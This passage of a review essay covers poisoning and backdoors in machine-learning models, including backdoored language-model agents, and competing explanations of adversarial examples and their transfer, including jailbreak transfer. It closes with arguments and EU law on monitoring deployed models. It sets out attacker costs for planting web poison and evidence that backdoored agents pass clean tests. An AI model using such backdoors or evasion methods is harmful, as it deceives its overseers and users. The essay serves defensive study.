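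Carlini and colleagues suggested holding back each Wikipedia snapshot for a day and applying any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. They estimated that this would catch 90% of the vandalism that editors eventually undo, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay. Neither method helps with the web as a whole, which has no trusted original to compare with and no editors to correct it.

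Developers do filter web text before training on it, mainly to improve its quality. Graf and colleagues measured how much poison gets past these filters if an attacker posts it in the comments on other people's websites. They inserted the comments into stored copies of pages rather than live sites, and multiplied three probabilities:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

The first is the share of pages with a comment section, the second is the chance that a comment survives when software extracts the page's text, and the third is the chance that the page then passes the filters. About 0.13% of attempts would therefore succeed. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Automated posting makes this feasible, though many sites may block it in ways that are not visible in the stored copies.

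The filters removed nearly 95% of the poisoned pages, but they also removed about 93% of similar pages with their original comments. They were rejecting pages for low quality and hardly distinguished poisoned pages from unpoisoned ones. Poison in advertisements was less successful because the advertisement's text never appears in the version of the page that the crawler saves.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish poison of the kind Souly's team used, but preserved about two-thirds of false claims written in natural language. The factual-sounding documents in Hu's experiment look more like these false claims, although Graf and colleagues did not test those documents. The chat transcripts have a recognisable format that a filter could search for.

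### Removing a backdoor

If poison gets through, the developer has to find or erase its effects in the trained model. The Reject On Negative Impact test for spam filters compares models trained with and without the suspect data. It would miss a backdoor, because a backdoor causes no errors on clean data. Rando and colleagues point out that training one leading language model can cost millions of dollars, so researchers cannot afford to train even one clean copy for comparison. They add that a developer cannot list in advance every behaviour an attacker might plant.

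Further training on clean data is the least demanding remedy, but the evidence on it conflicts. In Graf's experiment with 0.1% poison, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the planted brand preference from 18.6 points to 7.4 in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest. Larger models therefore kept less of the poison's effect, whereas in Hu's experiment they kept more. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Graf's poison consisted of questions and answers, similar to the chat transcripts that worked poorly for Hu and colleagues. Also, a preference between car makers can come up in any conversation, whereas clean training data may never include the trigger that would expose a backdoor.

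Specialised tools have not solved the problem for image models. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in image networks, then trained the networks to suppress it so that it lay dormant until a customer fine-tuned the network on clean data. Of the seven defences they tried, six either could not reliably remove the backdoor without making the network much less useful or failed once the customer had fine-tuned it. The seventh could detect and repair the damage, but only in one family of models.

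Hu and colleagues conclude that developers cannot guarantee clean data. They recommend limiting what an agent may do and checking its commands before they run, because this kind of backdoor can do harm only through a command, whatever the trigger.

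## 2019 to 2026: explanations from what the models have learned

Evasion attacks fool even models trained on clean data, with no planted backdoor. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account explains how many small changes can add up to a large one, but not why a network is sensitive to particular patterns, or why a separately trained network is often sensitive to the same ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that many of these sensitivities come from patterns a network is right to learn, because they help it classify ordinary photographs. Researchers had tended to see the sensitivities as defects that better training would remove.

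### Useful but fragile patterns

Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label. People recognise a dog by its ears and tail, but a classifier may do just as well using a faint texture that is more common in photographs of dogs.

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

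$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it stays useful after the attacker has made the most harmful change $\delta$ in the permitted set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Bigr] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature, in their sense, predicts the label on ordinary images but not under attack. Suppose one feature is +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and the attacker's budget can move it by 0.1. Under attack, $y \cdot f$ is still at least 0.9, so the feature is robust. Another feature has the same values on ordinary images but measures a much fainter pattern, so the same budget can move it by 2. This is enough to turn +1 into −1, and a classifier that relies on the feature will then be wrong.

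A fragile feature can even be the better one to use. Ilyas and colleagues prove results about two classes whose measurements follow bell curves, and a small example shows the idea. One measurement averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. A second, independent measurement averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of only 0.05. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance:

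$$g(x) = x_1 + 40\,x_2$$

A typical cat scores 1 + 4 = 5. Lowering $x_2$ by 0.2 reduces the score to −3, while the same change to $x_1$ would leave it at 4.8. But ignoring $x_2$ would cut the classifier's accuracy on unaltered data from about 99% to 84%.

In the mathematical model, adversarial training makes the classifier behave as if every measurement varied more than it does, which reduces the weight on $x_2$. This is one way to understand why the defended networks on RobustBench lose accuracy on ordinary images. The loss isn't inevitable for all data, though. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a case in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training produces a fragile one.

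### Training on the wrong labels

To find out whether real datasets contain such features, they first tried to filter them out. For each training image, they picked another image at random and adjusted it until the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network gave nearly the same output for both. They gave the adjusted image the first image's label. Any pattern that this network ignores was left over from the random image, so it no longer predicted the label. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the normal CIFAR-10 test set. The last two columns show its accuracy under attacks of two sizes.

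| Training | No attack | Length 0.25 | Length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images filtered with a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images filtered with an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training produced a partly robust network when the only change was to filter the training images, so the training method cannot be the whole cause of the vulnerability. The network was still much less robust than one produced by adversarial training.

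The second experiment keeps the fragile features and makes everything else misleading:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. For each training image, choose another class and alter the image slightly until the network assigns it to that class. On CIFAR-10 the change had a length of at most 0.5.
3. Relabel the altered image with that class.
4. Train a new network on the altered images alone.
5. Test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

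The training images look to a person like normal photographs with the wrong labels, but the new network still learned to classify real photographs. The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
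| Altered images, always the next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strictest test. If the rule turns cats into "deer", every training image that visibly shows a cat has the label "deer". A network that learned from the visible animal would wrongly call a real cat a deer. A network can label real cats correctly only by using the slight changes from step 2, so those changes must contain patterns that also occur in real photographs. Guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10.

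This suggests that attacks transfer because networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile features, so an attack that reverses those features in one network reverses them in another. Ilyas and colleagues had used a network called ResNet-50 to make the images with "next class" labels, and they trained five network designs on them. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images. The explanation also fits the counter-example in which two accurate models did not share adversarial examples, since one model relied on an XOR pattern that the other could not use.

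### Bugs as well

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several replies. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that worked on one network and no other. For a target network $f$ and ten further networks $f_i$, his attack minimises

$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

The first term pushes $f$ towards the wrong class $t$, and the second keeps the other ten on the correct class $y$. He then repeated the "next class" experiment with these images. Both attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255.

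| Attack | Fools the target | Fools a freshly trained network | New network's accuracy on real photographs | New network answers with the next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Built not to transfer | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The non-transferring examples were almost as effective against their target but contained nothing that a new network could use on real photographs. They exploit errors particular to one network, which most people would call bugs. Even with ordinary PGD, the new network followed the visible object more often than the hidden pattern. When Nakkiran limited the total length of the change instead, the network followed the hidden pattern slightly more often, by 33.2% to 27.3%. How much a network learns from fragile features evidently depends on the attack that supplies them.

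He also made a dataset that, by his reckoning, has no fragile features. Every image is all black or all white with a little noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand very large changes to these images. But he also trained a deep network until it had memorised almost all 10,000 examples, including the mislabelled ones. It failed on nearly every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel, on a scale from −1 (black) to +1 (white). The network was robust when he stopped training early. The cause here was overfitting, which means learning the accidents of the training set.

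Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, questioned the random-label version of the experiment because an attack might add a faint trace of a robust feature, such as an ear, that the new network could learn from. He calculated that such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the network's 88% accuracy. The "next class" version is much less open to this objection, because relying on robust features there would lead the network to the wrong answer. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn to classify real images from a training set of unaltered images that are all mislabelled. He concluded that the original result was a special case of learning from another model's errors.

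Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted most of this. A moderately accurate model might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog", and a second model trained on that label would learn the same association. They argued that this fits their own explanation, because the association helps the second model only if it holds in real photographs. They also wrote that they had meant that removing the bugs would not be enough, not that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. Nakkiran's examples supported their account of transfer, because the examples that failed to transfer were also the ones from which a new network learned nothing.

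Nakkiran's objection is harder to answer. He considered the definition empty because every dataset has non-robust features under it. Adding a fragile pattern that predicts nothing to a robust feature may produce a sum that counts as useful and non-robust. Engstrom and colleagues conceded this, but replied that such features could not explain the experiment's result. An attack would alter only the useless part of the sum, so a network trained on the altered images would fail on real photographs. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence than the formal theory built around it.

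Nakkiran also pointed out that the experiment could be used for clean-label poisoning. If an attacker altered every training image towards the next class but left the correct labels in place, the trained network should, by the same logic, classify cats as birds and dogs as deer about 44% of the time. The attacker would need to change the whole training set, which is far more access than poisoners of web data have.

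Whether a fragile feature counts as a defect depends partly on whose standard one applies. *Distill*'s commentators and the MIT team called these features incomprehensible to people, but *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, cites an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image and did well above chance on most of the images. The paper accepts that the features are useful for predicting labels in new data, and suggests that people may miss them because our eyesight is less acute or we cannot take in patterns spread across a whole image. Using these features is not an error about the data, but it is still a mistake for the owner of a classifier that will face attackers to rely on them.

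### The geometry of many dimensions

Another explanation is that, in a space with many dimensions, almost every input can lie close to an error even if errors are rare. This explanation does not depend on what a network has learned.

If points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, the typical size of any one coordinate is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.036 for the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image. A classifier that errs only on a cap at the top of the sphere, where the first coordinate is more than two standard deviations above 0 (0.071), is wrong on only about 2.3% of the points. But half of all points have a first coordinate above 0, and a step of about 0.07 takes any of them into the cap. Two random points, by comparison, are typically 1.4 apart. The cap is the best case for the defender, because by a classic theorem about spheres, an error region of any other shape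 with the same share of the points is within the same distance of at least as many of them.

Ilyas and colleagues object that the sphere argument proves a limit only for certain kinds of data, and photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere. Researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard datasets, so such a limit cannot fully explain why ordinary classifiers do so badly on the same data. In the "next class" experiment, a network trained on adversarial examples learned to recognise real photographs, which would not happen if those examples were merely nearby errors. The sphere argument also does not explain why two networks err in the same places. It may still identify a limit on robustness that current defences have not reached.

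A related proposal is that models are vulnerable because they are trained on too little data. In one theoretical model, a single example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning a robust one takes a number of examples that grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. Ilyas and colleagues regard this as compatible with their view, since a learner that discards fragile features gets less information from each example and so needs more examples.

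### Features that share space

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, look for the cause of this vulnerability inside the network. They use "feature" to mean a property that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Each feature has a direction $v_i$ in the space of a layer's outputs, and the layer's output $h$ is roughly the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength $a_i$ of its feature.

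A layer with 500 outputs has room for only 500 directions at right angles to each other. A network can represent more features than that by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. Reading feature $j$ from the layer then gives

$$v_j^{\top} h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j^{\top} v_i)$$

The first term is the feature's true strength, and the sum is interference from the other features. The interference stays small on ordinary inputs because most features are absent. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 100 others. If two of those are present at strength 1, they shift the reading by 0.1. An attacker who adds all 100 at strength 0.1, a combination that natural inputs almost never produce, shifts it by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5.

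Stevinson and colleagues tested this on an artificial task. The input is a list of numbers, each of which counts as evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. Because a formula gives the answer, they could check that an attack had not changed the true class. Their network squeezes the input through a narrow layer, $h = W_e x$, and then computes a score $w_c^{\top} h$ for each class $c$. To move an input from class $s$ to class $t$, the attacker wants to raise

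$$(w_t - w_s)^{\top} W_e\,\delta$$

as far as possible with a perturbation $\delta$ of limited length. A product like this is largest when the two vectors point the same way, so the optimal perturbation is

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$$

The attack therefore changes the evidence for every class, even those unrelated to $s$ or $t$, in proportion to how much that class's direction overlaps with $w_t - w_s$, which is why a precise perturbation can look arbitrary.

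The attacks that PGD found closely matched this prediction. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored 0. The formula gives the gradient of the score difference in any linear network of this kind, with or without superposition, which makes the match less surprising.

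Changing the amount of superposition is a better test. When the narrow layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network gave each class a direction perpendicular to the others, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Adding classes without widening the layer steadily lowered robust accuracy. When the researchers forced one class to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs.

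The same account predicts when attacks transfer. Rotating all the directions in a layer together leaves the overlaps unchanged, so two networks that differ only by a rotation have the same optimal attacks. Attacks should therefore transfer when training leads networks to similar arrangements, and Stevinson and colleagues found that the similarity depends on the data. With seven classes in two dimensions and independent inputs, networks arranged the classes differently in each training run, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When every class tended to occur with its neighbours in a circle, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred.

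### From toy networks to image networks

Experiments on photographs provide weaker support. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the final scores. They used the overlaps to predict how an attack would change the scores of classes other than $s$ and $t$. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer but only 0.16 with ten dimensions, one per class. In two dimensions there are few ways to move towards one class and away from another, so the narrow layer itself explains part of the high correlation. The network with the two-dimensional layer was also only 59% accurate, compared with 89% for the wider one.

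Successful attacks on the wider network must have worked mostly in some other way, perhaps through overlaps in earlier layers, which this test did not measure. Widely used networks do have more features than dimensions. ResNet-18, for example, sorts ImageNet images into 1,000 classes using 512 dimensions. A common training technique that keeps weights small can also create an unintended bottleneck. As Stevinson and colleagues strengthened it, the number of dimensions their network effectively used fell from 29 to 6 and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and may be a secondary cause in networks with spare dimensions.

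Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, had proposed the same hypothesis a year earlier and went further, suggesting that superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples. Their toy network compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and tried to reconstruct them. Making the features rarer caused the network to store more of them and become easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. But vulnerability dipped when the network stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, so it depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many are stored.

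For a real network, ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, because they had no way to adjust superposition. They also could not measure it directly, so they used a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a layer's output from a few features at a time, and assumed that more superposition makes this harder. The autoencoder rebuilt the outputs of adversarially trained networks more accurately. In the network's last stage, PGD images also activated about 2.8 times as many of the autoencoder's features as clean images did. Both findings fit the hypothesis, but some other effect of adversarial training could explain the more accurate rebuilding.

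The two superposition papers differ from Ilyas and colleagues on where fragility comes from. Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to fragile patterns in the data, while Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust or fragile depending on how the network stores it. Gorton and Lewis try to explain the mislabelled-image result by proposing that attacks activate overlapping combinations of features that are useful in themselves, but they did not test this. The data-based explanation still has more direct evidence for photographs.

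### What recent transfer results favour

In 2024 two research groups had found that images designed to jailbreak one vision-language model, which reads both pictures and text, seemed not to work on others. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proposed that attacks on a model's input can transfer, while attacks on its internal representations usually cannot. Imagine two networks that give the same output for every input but whose internal layers are rotated relative to each other. Any altered input affects both equally. A change made directly to the internal layer of the first network points in a random direction for the second. With $H$ dimensions, it keeps on average only about

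$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

of its effect, and is as likely to help as to harm. For 512 dimensions that is 3.5%.

Experiments by Gupta and colleagues followed this pattern. They trained ten CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Perturbations of the image transferred between the networks, but equally successful perturbations of inner layers mostly did not, except occasionally in the first layer. In language models, they optimised 80 vectors that enter the model ahead of the user's words, and these rarely worked on another model. Jailbreaks written as text transferred between vision-language models, though success ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the target. Gupta and colleagues fit image jailbreaks into their scheme by treating a picture as a change to the language model's internal state. This choice is debatable because an attacker supplies the picture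 as an input.

These results count against the idea that networks share internal coordinates, but they do not distinguish between the two main accounts. Every network can access fragile patterns in the data through its input, and rotation does not affect Stevinson and colleagues' attacks either. Gupta's proof assumes that the networks agree on every input, including attacked ones, but it does not explain why separately trained networks would agree on attacked inputs. In Stevinson's toy task with independent inputs, they did not.

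Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, studied transfer between four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, with changes of up to 4 levels per pixel. They describe a weakness common to the whole family, but the raw figures are low. On average, 5.8% of attacks transferred, while attacks made directly on these classifiers succeeded 14% to 42% of the time. Transfer therefore recovered roughly a fifth of what a white-box attacker could achieve. PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled it every time, but fooled three other ordinary classifiers in only 2.8% of cases. (The paper's much higher average of 80.4% is for defences that clean an image before passing it to a classifier, and all of those shared the same classifier.)

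Attacks made on robust networks fooled ordinary ones more often than the reverse. Attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time, while attacks in the other direction succeeded 5.6% of the time. With a larger budget of 16 levels, attacks made on a robust network called Swin-B fooled ordinary classifiers in 78.5% of cases, compared with 6.2% for attacks made on the ordinary ResNet-50. The account of Ilyas and colleagues would predict this asymmetry. Ordinary networks use both robust and fragile features, so an attack strong enough to change robust features harms both kinds of network, while an attack on fragile features fails against a network that does not use them. The superposition account allows for the same result if robust networks arrange their features alike, but does not predict the asymmetry. The low transfer between ordinary classifiers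 at 4 levels also suggests that much of what PGD exploits is specific to one network, as Nakkiran found.

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) separated the effects of data and network design. They trained 60 detectors of AI-manipulated face images, combining six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of manipulated images. They used a version of AutoAttack and a second attack that, like the one behind the 3D-printed turtle, had to keep working under random changes to the image, though here the changes were small. The table shows how many percentage points the transfer rate rose when detectors shared each property, with the other measured properties held fixed.

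| Shared property | AutoAttack | Attack that survives small image changes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Set of manipulated images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type of design | 3.7 | 7.1 |

The second column of figures supports explanations based on data, whether the data contains fragile patterns or shapes how networks store their features. The AutoAttack results are harder to explain by data alone, because sharing a design mattered most even when the training data was held fixed. One plausible explanation is that an attack that doesn't need to survive small changes can exploit details of one design, while the more demanding attack has to use patterns that several networks learned. Mamede and colleagues suggest something similar, but they did not examine the networks' gradients or internal features, and they trained each combination only once.

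They also found that a low average can hide a serious weakness. Images made with a single surrogate fooled another detector 7% of the time on average with AutoAttack and 20% with the second attack. But 64% of images could be made to fool the target using at least one combination of surrogate and attack, even after excluding surrogates that shared the target's design or were trained on its full set of manipulated images. That figure is an upper limit, since an attacker would need feedback from the target, or many attempts, to find the version that works.

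## 2018 to 2026: how the attacks became a reason for continuous oversight

None of these explanations lets the owner of a malware detector or a face recognition gate predict every input that will fool it, so the owner has to decide what to do with a model that probably has undiscovered weaknesses. From 2018 onwards, researchers, security engineers and governments increasingly argued that testing before release is not enough. They called for continuous oversight, which means monitoring a deployed model's inputs, outputs and updates throughout its use, with people able to intervene.

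### Two arms races

Biggio and Roli described security as an arms race that a designer can run reactively or proactively. In the reactive race, an attacker finds a way past the system, and the designer then studies the attack and builds a countermeasure. Filter makers fought image spam this way. In the proactive race, the designer works out before release who might attack the system and how, simulates those attacks, adds countermeasures where they seem necessary, and repeats the process.

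They urged designers to be more proactive, because a countermeasure built after an attack comes too late for the first victims. But a designer can simulate only the attacks that someone has thought of. They called the others "unknown unknowns", borrowing Donald Rumsfeld's phrase. They also wrote that in some applications, reacting to past attacks may work better than relying purely on preparation for future ones.

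Biggio and Roli's reactive defences already include most elements of continuous oversight. The model's owner tries to spot new attacks early, retrains the model often, and has experts check its decisions against the true classes. Honeypots, which are services left vulnerable on purpose, collect new spam and malware. Software can also raise an alarm when incoming data drifts. Biggio and Roli also wanted models to recognise unfamiliar inputs and ask a person for help, but did not specify how to organise those people. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* notes that a security practitioner might call these defences "continuous monitoring and evaluation".

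### A fallible part of a larger system

Two years later, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, reported on attacking deployed machine learning systems that had millions of users. The team, most of whom worked at Microsoft, had full access to the code and the models. They did not name the product or publish success rates, so their account is closer to expert testimony than to an experiment.

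Many of the weaknesses the team found were in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, later models received data they were not designed to handle. Making each model more accurate would not have fixed this. The team also judged that crude attacks were more likely than carefully computed perturbations and just as hard to stop. For example, a driver-assistance system may brake for a picture of a stop sign that an attacker projects onto the road.

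Evtimov and colleagues borrowed a principle from systems security called the work factor. Perfect security is usually impossible, so the defender tries to make an attack take more effort than it is worth to the attacker. Their own attacks seldom worked at the first attempt, even though they knew every component and weight of the system. A system that detects a run of suspicious inputs and stops answering therefore deprives the attacker of attempts they need. In video, the misclassification tended to come and go from frame to frame, which can serve as a warning. Both defenses depend on monitoring the system while it runs.

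They also found that models were slow to update. Other programs relied on the distribution of a model's outputs, so engineers had to keep the old version running beside the new one until enough new data had built up. Known weaknesses therefore went unfixed for long periods. The team recommended leaving the model unchanged and surrounding it with separate guards, which engineers can replace quickly when a new attack appears.

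The safeguards are often learned models too, and attackers may be able to fool them. These safeguards may also have less training data than the models they protect. In speech recognition, the benchmark for detecting fake recordings had 18,000 utterances, while a standard recognition dataset had over 65,000. Evtimov and colleagues expected their short-term measures to work only for a while.

### Giving model weaknesses a number

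Security teams track ordinary software flaws through a list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which had about 140,000 numbered entries by August 2020. A CVE number matters because US government rules require civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, and officials usually take "known" to mean listed in a national database that accepts only flaws with CVE numbers.

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* is a thought experiment about assigning CVE numbers to weaknesses in machine learning, with CERT/CC's note on forced misclassification as the test case. The note appears to qualify for a number under the CVE list's rules. A single number would cover every system trained by gradient descent, because nobody knows a secure way to use the method. The usual severity formula gives the weakness 10.0, the maximum, because an attack can come over a network, needs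 no password or user mistake, and could in the worst case crash a car. The paper treats this score mainly as a sign that the formula does not suit learned models.

The number would be less useful than it is for ordinary software. Security teams normally run a scanner to find affected products, but vendors rarely disclose which algorithm a product uses. An administrator who found an affected product would have no patch to install. Several of the CERT/CC staff who discussed the idea preferred to treat such weaknesses as a general category of flaw. A number could still make owners aware of the risk, so that they reconsider whether they need the system or how well they have protected it.

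Evtimov and colleagues proposed a related database in which people would share examples of failure, such as videos where a detector misses an important object. If one owner found a failure through monitoring, other owners could train on the example or add a check for it.

### The argument and its premises

These works each supply part of an argument. Set out in full, it runs:

1. A model's accuracy on ordinary test data says little about how it behaves under attack.
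2. Nobody can list all of its weaknesses before release.
3. A defence that stops today's attacks may fall to a later one.
4. Secrecy protects a model only weakly, because attacks transfer.
5. A model with a backdoor can pass every test on clean data.
6. Attackers adapt after release.
7. The harm that remains possible is too great to accept without further checks.
8. Approval before release is therefore not enough.

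Steps 1 to 6 are empirical, but the conclusion also requires step 7, which is a judgement about acceptable risk. The same evidence might justify constant monitoring for a border camera but no monitoring for an app that sorts holiday photographs.

There is strong evidence that a model's accuracy in ordinary tests does little to predict how it will perform under attack. The eight spam filters that Biggio, Fumera and Roli attacked had performed about equally well in ordinary tests. But this evidence supports better testing as much as it supports oversight. Testing two models before release against attacks of increasing strength, as Biggio and Roli recommend, may show that the more accurate one fails under weaker attacks.

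Whether anyone can list a model's weaknesses in advance depends on how many different inputs it can receive. A filter with 20 yes-or-no features has only 2²⁰ possible inputs, about a million, and its owner could test every one. A photograph has far too many possible variations for that. A certificate from randomized smoothing rules out attacks that stay within a small radius of the original input, but it does not cover a projected stop sign. Researchers often limit the size of the attacker's change to make the mathematics tractable. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* objects that computer permissions are usually all or nothing, so someone who can alter a file at all can alter it as much as they like.

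The long series of broken image defences supports the claim that a defence may be broken later, but not that every defence will be. Adversarial training held up in 2018 when seven other defences failed, and no later attack can overturn a correct proof of robustness.

The premise that secrecy is a weak defence needs the most qualification. Attacks transfer well in some settings and hardly at all in others, such as the tests of hidden traffic signs on commercial cars. Evtimov and colleagues point out that publishing a model's weights makes attacks strictly easier, and that attackers who can only send queries usually need far more of them. Secrecy therefore makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them. This still favours oversight, because the owner has a chance to notice an attacker who must send thousands of queries.

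Several experiments confirm that a backdoored model can pass clean tests. In one, Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents matched clean ones on standard benchmarks. A monitor only has to recognise the bad behaviour when an attacker uses the trigger, whereas a tester has to guess the trigger first.

There is good evidence that attackers adapt in spam and malware, where people make money by getting past detection, but less evidence elsewhere. Biggio and Roli cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who talked to it. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours because it had begun posting racist comments. They also mention an accusation that the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab had fed misleading samples to VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, to poison its competitors' products. Kaspersky denied it. Justin Mason had seen no spammers using published poisoning attacks. Biggio and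 Roli suggest comparing the attacks that occur in practice with the ones researchers assume, which is another reason to watch deployed systems.

The premises therefore support the claim that some risk remains after testing before release. They do not show that monitoring would reduce that risk, because this depends on how many attacks a monitor catches.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts parts of this argument into law for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI used for listed sensitive purposes, such as hiring and biometric identification, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices.

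Article 15 requires the systems it covers to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity "throughout their lifecycle". Where appropriate, providers must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" both of the main attacks in this field: attempts to poison the training data or pretrained components, and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Providers can take preventive measures before release, but they can detect and respond to attacks on a working system only once it is in use.

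Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to notice anomalies, guard against relying on the system too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". For remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This guards against an attacker who makes the system mistake one person for another, but does little against someone who evades recognition, because there is then no match to confirm.

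Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale. Under the 2024 text, as reproduced on the legal website Springlex, they must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. They use this data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those in Articles 14 and 15.

As of December 2026, most of this has not taken effect. An amending act that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 15. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the current dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment, puts the delay at 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for products.

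It is less clear whether the monitoring duty in Article 72 already applies. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes a postponement of sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, but Article 72 is in a later chapter. The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the duty as applying since 2 August 2026 to providers of high-risk AI in certain regulated products. The duty can have only limited effect for now, because the requirements that providers are supposed to monitor do not yet apply.

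The amendment also changed the monitoring rules. The 2024 text called for a binding template for providers' monitoring plans by February 2026. The new version instead requires the European Commission to issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first of the postponed dates.

Technical standards are late as well. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. European Parliament Research reports that by October 2026 only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. Providers can also meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by satisfying the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on digital products, to the extent that the product's declaration of conformity covers those requirements.

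### Official guidance elsewhere

Outside the EU, the main official texts on these attacks are advisory. One is the taxonomy that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2025. It sorts attacks by the kind of AI system, the stage at which the attacker intervenes, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It covers evasion, poisoning and attacks on privacy, and for generative models it adds misuse, in which an attacker gets round restrictions on the model's output. The taxonomy also gives engineers and regulators a common vocabulary and describes known mitigations and their limits.

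Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies in other countries published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* in 2023. The last of its four parts, on operation and maintenance, advises owners to watch for sudden and gradual changes in a system's behaviour, log its inputs where privacy law allows, treat updates as a possible way in for attackers, and share what they learn. The British government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) similarly recommends that operators keep logs and analyse them for anomalies and security breaches.

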